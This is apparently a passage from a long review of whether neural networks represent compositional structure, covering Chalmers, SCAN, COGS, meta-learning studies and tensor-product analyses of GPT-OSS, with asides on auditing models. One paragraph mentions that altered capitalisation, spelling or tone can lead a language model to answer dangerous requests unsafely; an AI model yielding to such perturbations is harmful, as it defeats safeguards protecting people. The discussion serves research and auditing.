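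Eliminativists would have a stronger case if networks could process the structure of a sentence without taking the sentence apart. Chalmers described an experiment of this kind in 1990, the same year as his "simplest refutation" of Fodor and Pylyshyn. He trained one network to compress sentences like "John loves Michael" into codes, and another to convert the code for an active sentence into that for its passive version, "Michael is loved by John".

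The encoder was a recursive auto-associative memory, a design by Jordan Pollack. It takes three vectors of 13 numbers, one for each branch of a tree, and learns to compress them into a single vector of 13 numbers from which it can rebuild all three. It encodes an active sentence in one step. A passive sentence contains phrases, so the encoder compresses the phrases first and then compresses the results. Five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones, and the encoder learned to encode and decode all 250.

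Chalmers trained the second network on 75 randomly chosen pairs of active and passive codes, then gave it the codes of the 50 remaining active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentences. A network trained to convert passive to active was also correct every time.

Chalmers's result is a good counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that constituents must actually occur in a representation to have effects, because nothing like the word "John" occurs in the 13 numbers and the second network never extracts it. The perfect score on new sentences also rules out a lookup table, which would have done no better than chance on them. Chalmers concluded that the network does not implement a classical process, since a classical process would first extract the parts.

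The test was easy in some respects. The 75 training sentences were 60 percent of all the possible ones, and Chalmers acknowledged that people need far fewer. Each name would have been the subject of about fifteen training sentences, so the network probably never had to handle a familiar name in an unfamiliar position, as Hadley later required for what he called strong systematicity.

Chalmers had also trained the encoder on every test sentence. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, the encoder generalised only to a limited extent when he trained it on a random sample instead. The paper attributes this to his choice of codes for the words, not to the encoder's design, and reports that 100 percent generalisation is possible on his original material.

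Chalmers was not arguing for eliminativism, and his result doesn't support it as strongly as it may seem to. A process that never extracts the parts of a sentence can still follow an exact symbolic rule. The tensor product code for "Ann loves Bill" in the earlier example had the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a network replaces each row (x, y) with

(0.6x + 0.8y, 0.8x − 0.6y)

The rows become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which is the code for "Bill loves Ann". The network never recovers either name, and the same four weights would work for any other pair. Yet "swap the subject and the object" describes the operation exactly. Chalmers's second network may do something similar or something much messier, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

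### Symbols as a description of the problem

A milder recent view keeps symbols but moves them out of the mechanism. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, base it on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. To explain how birds fly, one can give the principles of aerodynamics or describe feathers, muscles and bones. For a mind, the computational level specifies the problem and its ideal solution, and the algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps that the mind uses to approximate that solution. (Marr's third level concerns the physical machinery.)

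Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematic and productive thought as evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues reply that neural networks now behave in similar ways. For example, about 67 percent of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 generated had grammatical structures absent from its training data. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols are still needed at the computational level, because these networks learned from data produced by symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and computer code. A network trained to approximate a grammar will behave much as the grammar predicts, whatever its internal mechanism.

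This undermines the inference from systematic behaviour to symbolic mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms aren't symbolic. Networks might have succeeded by learning to implement symbols, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. They describe implementation and elimination as opposite ends of a range and expect the truth to lie in between.

Proponents of this view also cite behaviour that symbols describe badly. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. "Refuse dangerous requests" may be a good description of what the developers wanted, but a mechanism that followed this rule would not be affected by capitalisation. Like people, language models also tend to let knowledge of the world interfere with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

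*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) takes the related view that symbols are primarily tools for communication. Agents also use them internally to describe and justify patterns of neural activity, but the thinking occurs in the neural activity itself. If this is true of language models, an auditor shouldn't assume that a model's explanation of its decision, however clear, describes the computation that produced the decision.

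An auditor could still use a symbolic description at the computational level as a specification. For example, the rule "Pay only accounts that the customer named" defines what would count as an error by the bank's model, but it does not show whether the model will make one.

### The case against explaining models from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a practical objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large AI models are complex systems, which people can rarely understand by tracing the interactions of small parts. A model can take up a terabyte, roughly as much as the text of a million long books, and it may be impossible to explain one briefly enough for a person to understand. They recommended starting instead with large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty.

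The patterns they wanted to study have readable labels, so this isn't quite eliminativism. But a pattern that tends to accompany honesty is not a rule that a proof checker could verify, so their approach wouldn't provide a symbolic audit either.

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that they don't need to explain a whole model at once. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers usually look for a circuit, the part of a network that causes its behaviour on one task, and they have found interpretable circuits for subject-verb agreement. Griffiths and colleagues describe another circuit, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. People can follow this account easily, even though the whole model is far too large to follow.

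The same example also supports the critics, because small changes in syntax can break the circuit. If each explanation covers only one sentence pattern, an auditor could have thousands to find. The defenders' best answer is that the components are often modular and that researchers have found some of the same circuits in other tasks and languages. Whether short explanations can cover much of a model's behaviour depends largely on how far this reuse extends.

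Millière and Buckner also warn that training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that is all it does. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a model made of units and weights has no symbols. Causal interventions on the trained model can help to determine whether it has them.

### Where a readable account would fail

For audits, eliminativism implies that a readable symbolic account will exist for some tasks but will fail where the network's behaviour departs from rules. Training on grammar, arithmetic and code rewards a network for behaving as rules require, so rules should often fit its behaviour on those tasks. Limitivists also expect exceptions, but they hope that a theory of the network will explain where they occur, as Smolensky's theory did for the network that broke Ohm's law only when it had to. Eliminativists have no reason to expect the symbolic account itself to show where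 it will fail, just as the rule "add -ed" does not show that "pling" is a risky case.

A symbolic audit could fail even if rules can be found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aizawa argued in 1994 that anyone who can describe a network's representations can always supply exact rules relating them. Marcello Guarini replied that such rules are irrelevant if the aim is to model thinking. They may not help an audit either, because in the worst case there would be one rule for each input. An auditor would then have to keep adding exceptions to a short rule until nobody could read it.

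To test the prediction, auditors could write a symbolic account from one set of cases, stop revising it, and try it on cases that differ in ways the account treats as irrelevant. The bank's rule about named accounts might hold for 10,000 carefully typed requests and fail for one in capital letters. An account of addition in terms of carrying digits might fail in the same way if the model adds by combining rough heuristics. Eliminativism would be hard to defend if the account kept predicting correctly on such cases and also predicted the effects of changing the network's internal representations.

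## Whether trained networks behave systematically

If a symbolic description of a network is exactly right, the network's behaviour must follow its rules, and any apparent exception must have another explanation, such as limited memory. Implementationalists should therefore expect a network that has learned a rule to apply it to every new word that fits. Limitivists should expect some exceptions that a theory of the network can explain, and eliminativists should expect success to depend on how closely a new case resembles the training data.

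Researchers can compare these expectations by leaving certain combinations of words out of a network's training and then testing the network on them.

### Hadley's grades of systematicity

How hard such a test is depends on what the training data leave out. In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three grades of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues describe as follows:

- **Weak systematicity** is the ability to handle new combinations of words when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should be able to process "Mary loves John".
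- **Quasi-systematicity** extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, as long as each word in the clause has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.
- **Strong systematicity** is the ability to handle words in positions they never occupied in training, including positions inside embedded clauses.

A network could be weakly systematic even if it had unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, because it could learn both during training. To be strongly systematic, it has to derive what a word means in a new position from what it has learned about the word and the position separately. Hadley thought strong systematicity was the closest to human ability. He reviewed the connectionist models of the time and concluded that none was as systematic as people.

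### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, repeated Hadley's inquiry with more modern networks. Their test, SCAN, asks a network to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks and tested them on commands missing from the training data:

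| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and to output JUMP for "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK). JUMP appeared in training only for the command "jump" on its own.

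Accuracy rose gradually with more examples. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", the best network got 38 percent of the other combinations right, and after 32 it got 88 percent. A system that had a rule for "twice" and learned that "jump" was a verb should have improved all at once.

Lake and Baroni examined the errors of one typical network in the "turn left" test and found that all 45 were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. The network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command but not the second. A network with 90 percent accuracy can therefore seem to follow a rule with occasional random errors, even though those errors make no sense under the rule.

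A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni taught a network that "I am daxy" is "je suis daxiste" in French and tested it on eight variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training.

Later networks did better on SCAN, but it was unclear what their success meant. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, reports that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, generalised better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), by Jasmijn Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to Vegner and colleagues, simple modelling tricks can produce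 good scores without structured representations.

### A hedgehog in a new position

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, designed a test that is closer to ordinary English. The network has to translate a sentence into a logical formula that specifies who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts give each word's position, counting from zero. The formula means that there was an eating event in which a hedgehog did the eating and the cake was eaten.

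In the training data, "hedgehog" appears in a single sentence, as the subject. The test includes sentences where it is the object, such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is one of 21 types of generalisation, each tested with 1,000 sentences. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a new position or construction. The other three are structural. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. In the other two, the test sentences are more deeply nested than any in training.

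Kim and Linzen trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on about 24,000 examples. The networks got 96 to 99 percent of new sentences right on a test that resembled the training data, but only 16 to 35 percent on the generalisation test. How well a network generalised also depended partly on chance, since scores on the generalisation test varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

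Low scores on COGS may also reflect the notation. *ReCOGS* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) identified three incidental details of the COGS formulas that strongly affect performance. For example, a network that has seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object has never had to give such a phrase the low subscripts that a subject needs. When Wu and colleagues changed the notation but not the meanings, the same kinds of network did much better on the structural types. A poor score on the original test therefore doesn't by itself show that a network cannot work out what a sentence means.

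*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) objects that the test's lexical types are too easy because a network only has to fill fixed templates. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example also involves filling a template, since "Bill loves Ann" has the same form as "Ann loves Bill". The lexical types are therefore a fair test of systematicity, while the structural types come closer to testing productivity.

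### Practice with invented languages

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn general rules if they practised on many small tasks with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality, and said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

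The network practised on 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented language. Every language had four words for coloured circles and three function words that rearranged or repeated circles. In the language that Lake and Baroni used for testing, the words could have these meanings:

| Phrase | Output | What the function word does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
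| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |

In each episode, the network received example phrases with their outputs, plus a new phrase to translate. The words changed meaning between episodes, so memorising that "dax" is red would not have helped, and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples each time. It was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which Lake and Baroni kept fixed during testing.

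Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and translated 10 new phrases. People's answers were exactly right 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.4 percent for answers sampled from the most systematic network. On phrases whose outputs were longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 percent right and the network 77.8 percent. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. This network came from the best of ten training runs, but the average run still reached 92.9 percent.

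The network also made some human-like mistakes, such as translating every word as a single circle, even the function words. This resemblance is less impressive than the accuracy, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training data at about the rate at which people made them. It also did not show that the network was a better model of people than a symbolic one, because a symbolic model that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes predicted the human answers about equally well. The network did better than the symbolic model in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of phrases without seeing any examples.

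Lake and Baroni also adapted the method to the older tests by shuffling the meanings of words during training. Compared with ordinary training of the same type of network, this cut the error rate from 99.27 to 0.22 percent on SCAN's "jump" test and from 6.08 to 0.87 percent on the lexical types in COGS. But the network failed every time on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three structural types in COGS.

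These failures fit a limit that Lake and Baroni acknowledged. Their method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the phrase to be translated is unlike the examples within its episode. They did not expect it to work on entirely new kinds of episode.

*From Frege to chatGPT* suggests that people may have the same limit. On this view, slow learning gives the network a faster way to learn from examples, and only the faster one generalises to new combinations. If human brains also acquired their compositional abilities through practice, it would be unfair to demand that networks generalise to tasks unlike any they have practised. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's method to abstract spatial reasoning, which suggests that the method isn't restricted to invented words. But the comparison with people only helps defend a network if it is systematic on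 the kinds of task it has practised.

### Failures inside and outside the practised range

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network often isn't systematic. They tested the version trained only on correct answers, so its errors could not come from imitating people. Using the same test language and examples, they generated 100 new phrases at random and tested each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

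They looked closely at one phrase, which in English rather than the invented words would be "red surround blue after blue thrice". The examples had shown the word for blue only by itself. "Red surround blue" means red blue red, "blue thrice" means blue blue blue, and "after" swaps the two parts, so the correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The network gave this answer for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments of words to colours, or 46 percent. Accepting a different way of grouping the words raises its score to 70 percent. Yet Lake and Baroni had reported success on an almost identical phrase, "blue surround blue after blue thrice".

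Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the examples might be responsible. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, the score rose to 64 percent, or 86 percent with the alternative grouping. This shows that the original order made the network look worse than it was, but also that the network was sensitive to the order, which has no bearing on what the words mean.

The choice of colour mattered as well. With the examples in their original order, the network got the phrase right 62 percent of the time when the examples showed green only by itself, but 16 percent of the time when they showed yellow only by itself. Shuffling the examples narrowed the gap, but yellow was still the worst colour at 41 percent. No rule in the language mentions yellow, so a symbolic description that predicted this behaviour would need an exception for yellow that has no basis in the grammar.

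Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rules slightly. All the function words in the practice episodes had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word that repeated a colour three times, but not one that repeated it nine times or gave it just once. With nine repetitions, it couldn't even copy an answer that was already among the examples. New networks trained without any rules that produced four circles could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although they had practised with three and five.

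The failure at nine is the least surprising, because the network had never produced more than eight circles and Lake and Baroni had already reported trouble with longer outputs. The failure at four is more serious, because it doesn't involve a longer output. Lake and Baroni's networks had learned 26 new rules with more than 99 percent accuracy, but all of those rules produced eight circles. The two results are compatible if the network learned to arrange circles in new ways only for the numbers of circles it had produced in training.

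Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases, which is one weakness of their re-examination. They strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and it would be odd if someone who could repeat a colour three or five times could not repeat it four times. But the people in the original experiment also made mistakes on almost a fifth of the phrases, and nobody knows how they would have done on the 25 that the network always got wrong.

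Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined Lake and Baroni's own test episodes. In 179 of the 200, the same combination of function-word rules had appeared in training, with only the names and colours changed. A good score on those episodes could therefore come partly from memory. On its three worst episodes, the network got 41, 52 and 54 percent of its answers right. In the lowest-scoring one, it kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice". Woydt and colleagues seem to have tested the version that had learned to make human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected, but not this many.

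For this network, the evidence favours eliminativism over the other two positions. Its success depended on which lengths and colours it had been trained on, and a theory of soft constraints would not obviously predict its exceptions. A limitivist could still hope to explain them by studying how training shaped the network's vectors.

### Testing larger language models

A network with 1.4 million weights is tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models. Lake and Baroni also gave their test to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It got 58 percent right when the examples and questions were ordered from shortest output to longest, which revealed some information about the answers, and 14 percent when the order was random. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58 percent as evidence against the idea that training on many tasks will produce systematic behaviour.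 But the result dates from 2023, and language models have improved so much since then that it should be treated only as a historical result.

Kim and Linzen could make sure that "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject because they wrote all the training data. The test would be harder to repeat on a current language model, because its training data covers much of the internet and contains the word in every grammatical position. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

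Invented words only partly solve the problem. Even if a model has never seen "dax", it has certainly seen instructions to repeat something three times. It may also have seen the tests, since Lake and Baroni published theirs. A perfect score would therefore show that the model can follow such rules, but not that it could have worked out how to combine them without similar training.

An auditor may not need to know how a model acquired a rule, as long as the model follows it consistently. Goodale and Mascarenhas were not writing about audits, but their results suggest that an auditor testing for this consistency should vary the order of the information as well as its wording. With the bank's model, the auditor could list the customer's accounts in a different order.

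### Behaviour and representation

Even perfect scores on such tests would not show whether a model's internal representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, a pattern in what a system does, from representational systematicity, a property of its internal representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representational systematicity. The lookup table for the four-sentence language is systematic only in its behaviour.

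Behaviour can still be evidence of systematic representations if only a system that has them could pass the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn would then infer that a network that passes has such representations. A network that passed without them would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but showing that it lacked them would require looking inside it. Such a test is also hard to design. Vegner and colleagues cite a study in which tests meant to measure the same ability ranked the same models differently.

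A network can perform well despite having a poor internal model. Researchers trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it became excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implied by its predictions included roads that do not exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. An auditor who tested only ordinary journeys could easily have concluded that it had learned the map.

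A network can also have a suitable representation and fail to use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer trained on tasks that combined a few hidden variables in different ways. The researchers could decode these variables from the transformer's activity, but the model failed on new combinations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the decoded variables directly. Psychologists face a similar difficulty with young children, who may know that a hidden object still exists but fail a test of this knowledge because they are distracted.

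Using a method called DISCOVER, McCoy and colleagues found evidence that trained networks represent many inputs as combinations of fillers and roles. This seems to conflict with the poor generalisation seen on SCAN and COGS. They suggest that the two can coexist because a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appear in its training data.

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec as an illustration. This older system learns one vector for each word. In a well-known result, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned how well this pattern holds, but McCoy and colleagues assume it for the sake of argument. Nothing in the system's design, which is only a table of vectors, makes related words have related vectors. Training produces the pattern by adjusting each vector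 separately. If the training text had never contained "queen", the system could not have learned a suitable vector for it, although the pattern would still hold for other words.

McCoy and colleagues present this as a possibility and leave open whether larger networks work this way. Lake and Baroni's first study contains some evidence that their recurrent networks did. They measured the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for different commands, which was 0.73 for "run" and "look". When the network had seen "jump" only by itself, the most similar vector to "jump" was that for "run", at just 0.15. When "jump" had appeared in as many combinations as the other verbs, its vector was close to theirs. The network could evidently represent "jump" like the other verbs, but it learned to do so only when it was trained on "jump" in combinations.

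If McCoy and colleagues' explanation is correct, a symbolic description of a model could be accurate for every combination that appeared in training and wrong for the rest. An auditor who found a compositional code for payments would still have to check whether it covered unusual combinations, such as a familiar customer asking to pay a familiar landlord in a currency that neither had used before.

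## Whether language models store structure as roles and fillers

Researchers have to look at a model's vectors to find out whether it has a compositional code. McCoy and colleagues used DISCOVER to test the hypothesis that trained networks, without being designed to, store structured information roughly as Smolensky proposed, as a sum of fillers bound to roles.

In DISCOVER, researchers guess which fillers and roles a network uses and fit an equation that builds vectors from them. They then replace the network's own vectors with the equation's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

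### A network that reverses lists

The simplest case is a network that reverses a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, reads the letters one at a time and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies on lists of one to six letters, and none made a mistake on test lists that were not in the training data. The 64 numbers must therefore specify both the letters and their order.

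The fillers here are the letters, but there are several plausible choices of roles. For the list Q M Z C, McCoy and colleagues tried these:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
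| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

For each scheme, the equation has a vector of 20 numbers for every letter and another for every role. It binds each letter to its role with an outer product, adds up the resulting tables of 400 numbers, and converts the total into a vector of 64 numbers:

v = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for the i-th letter and its role, W is a table of weights, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to bring v as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. The fitting doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder's response to the substituted vectors is an independent test.

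With bidirectional roles, the decoder produced the whole correct answer at least 99.98 percent of the time for every copy of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, and left-to-right roles did poorly. This makes sense because a network that has to output the last letter first needs to encode how far each letter is from the end. The bag of words, which ignores order, also did poorly.

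One might suspect that an equation with so many adjustable numbers could fit anything. But the equation is quite restrictive once someone has chosen the roles. With left-to-right roles, for example, it has to satisfy

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z)

and the same must hold for any other letters. Most ways of turning lists into vectors don't have this property. The number of roles doesn't explain the good fit either, because the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and fitted worse than the bidirectional scheme, which has 21.

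McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four network designs, including transformers, and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Bidirectional roles averaged 97.3 percent accuracy in the worst of the twelve combinations and over 99 percent in the others. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words worked fairly well. Networks seem to store order when their task requires it.

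### Networks that did not fit

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, which was later applied to language models. It tested six role schemes on recurrent networks that read a sequence of digits and reproduced it. A network that grouped the digits into a tree fitted well when the roles were positions in the tree and badly with every other scheme. A network that read the digits in both directions didn't fit any of the six. It was also the least accurate at the task, at 83 percent, so it may have had no reliable code for order, or it may have had one that the six schemes didn't cover.

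The 2018 paper also examined four systems that turned English sentences into vectors. On most tests, a bag of words approximated these vectors about as well as any structured scheme did. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, tree positions did noticeably better for the two systems that used trees. No scheme closely approximated the vectors from Skip-thought, one of the four systems. The researchers conjectured that the sentence vectors contained a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure. The hypothesis therefore largely failed for some predecessors of language models, and it could have failed for language models too.

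In 2020 Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky applied the method to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the test with commands like "jump twice". They had the method learn the roles, and they found a way to edit the network's vectors that the 2026 experiments use extensively.

### What the final period contains

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the period at the end. In the models they studied, a token's vector can reflect only that token and earlier ones, so the period's vector is the first that can reflect the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

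They first checked that the period's vector contains the sentence by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. They counted an answer as right only if every word was correct. The decoder was always right for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85 percent for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50 percent for complicated sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer".

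Then they gave the decoder vectors computed from the equation. With subject, verb and object as the roles, the decoder still reconstructed every simple sentence. For lists, vectors built with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real ones. Vectors built by using the previous noun as each noun's role worked much worse, even though that scheme had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had 12.

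For complicated sentences, bidirectional roles, which depend only on word order, fitted better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the decoder to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The period's representation apparently encodes a sentence mainly as a sequence of words, so it has constituents but is flatter than the tree a linguist would draw.

Because the researchers trained the decoder themselves, these experiments show what a period's vector contains. They don't show whether the language model uses it.

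### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To find out what a language model uses, McCoy and colleagues fed the equation's vectors back into the model. They chose GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, and gave it six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model chooses which of four conclusions follows from two premises
- predicting what a short Python program returns
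- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

GPT-OSS got 76 percent of the syllogisms and 94 percent of the passive sentences right, and scored over 96 percent on each of the other tasks.

The researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for every token of the question, and for the formatting tokens after it, in all 25 layers. They left the instructions and worked examples unchanged because these were the same in every prompt. The model then had to answer from the substituted vectors. Fitting and testing the equations took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

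The best role scheme assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, and that a role combines the positions of two tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would be the sum of three pairs:

| Filler | Role |
|---|---|
| The | the subject's article, in the vector for the verb |
| spy | the subject noun, in the vector for the verb |
| helped | the verb, in its own vector |

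Such roles let "spy" affect the vector for "helped" differently from the vector for "poet". The positions depended on the task. In the programming task, for example, one was the second letter of the list named x.

With this scheme, GPT-OSS's accuracy on the substituted vectors was within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token did worse, so the model seems to combine information about several tokens in one vector.

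This is a strong result, because an error in any of the 25 layers could have made the answer wrong. But the equation replaces only the model's representation of the question. GPT-OSS still works out the answer with its own weights, so a good fit doesn't show that it follows the rules of arithmetic or grammar to do so.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the equation is right about a vector's parts, changing one part should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. The list-reversing network, for example, normally turns W X C into C X W. The researchers take the encoder's vector for W X C, subtract the equation's vector for "C in third place" and add the one for "D in third place". The decoder should then output D X W. Such edits change every number in the vector, and they worked almost every time on the letter networks.

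The same method can move a word to a different role. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", for example, the researchers can subtract "clever" as the subject's adjective and add it as the object's adjective. The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS this requires many coordinated changes, because every later token's vector also contains "clever".

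McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3 percent. These are some of the results:

| Task | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Programming | Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Programming | Move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
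| Tense | Move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Most of these are better than the average, so some of the other kinds of edit must have worked less well.

The researchers could usually change a word nearly as well by editing only its own vector as by editing the other tokens' vectors too. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also edited the other tokens' vectors. So information about a word's identity seems fairly local, while information about structure is spread across the sentence. An auditor who looked only at the vector for "landlord" might identify the word but miss some of the information about whether the landlord was paying or being paid.

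An edit could also succeed just by changing a word's position in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, making "popular" describe the librarian moves it from fifth place to eighth. But in the first sentence the word moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second from the object to a phrase about the object. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other.

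Edits meant for the sentence in question worked 94 to 100 percent of the time. Those meant for the other sentence worked at most 7 percent of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons, but 38 to 61 percent of the time in the other four, which all involved relative clauses. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to structure. That seems right, though the four exceptions suggest that the model's roles for relative clauses depend partly on word order.

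The edits help answer Fodor and McLaughlin's argument that the constituents of a tensor product cannot cause anything. When researchers changed one constituent in GPT-OSS by a calculated amount, the model's answer usually changed as if the sentence itself had changed. The roles also don't come from the model's design, since GPT-OSS has no built-in vectors for positions and must have learned whatever position information the edits change.

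### Combinations the equation has never met

The experiments so far don't show whether the model represents "clever as the subject's adjective" by combining the word with its role. The model might instead have a separate vector for every word in every role, like the unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The equation could fit that kind of code too, because W can give every pair its own vector if the role and filler vectors are long enough.

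McCoy and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by leaving some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For example, they fitted it to sentences that included "scientist" but never as the subject, then tested it on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. The equation can predict the missing pair's vector if the model builds its vectors from shared parts, but has no basis for a prediction if the model has a separate vector for each pair.

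They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a network copies a list of six letters, and three of them are in positions where they never appeared in the data used to fit the equation. An equation that captures only familiar letter-position pairs can still place the other three letters correctly. The remaining three letters can fill the three gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six. For n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!. With a single unfamiliar pair, the chance is 1 because only one gap is left, so the informative cases have several unfamiliar pairs.

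The equation clearly outperformed this baseline for nearly all the letter networks, for the middle layers of all seven language models, and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. It also passed a check on artificial networks with known codes, generalising to new pairs only when the network combined roles with fillers.

The ordinary fitting procedure was enough for many of the letter networks and for the three grammar tasks in GPT-OSS, but the period vectors also needed a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than necessary. In a preliminary test on three of the language models, with five unfamiliar pairs per example, the equation was never right without the penalty and was right 86 to 90 percent of the time with it. Guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time. An equation can therefore fit familiar examples well without capturing anything about how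 the model combines roles with fillers.

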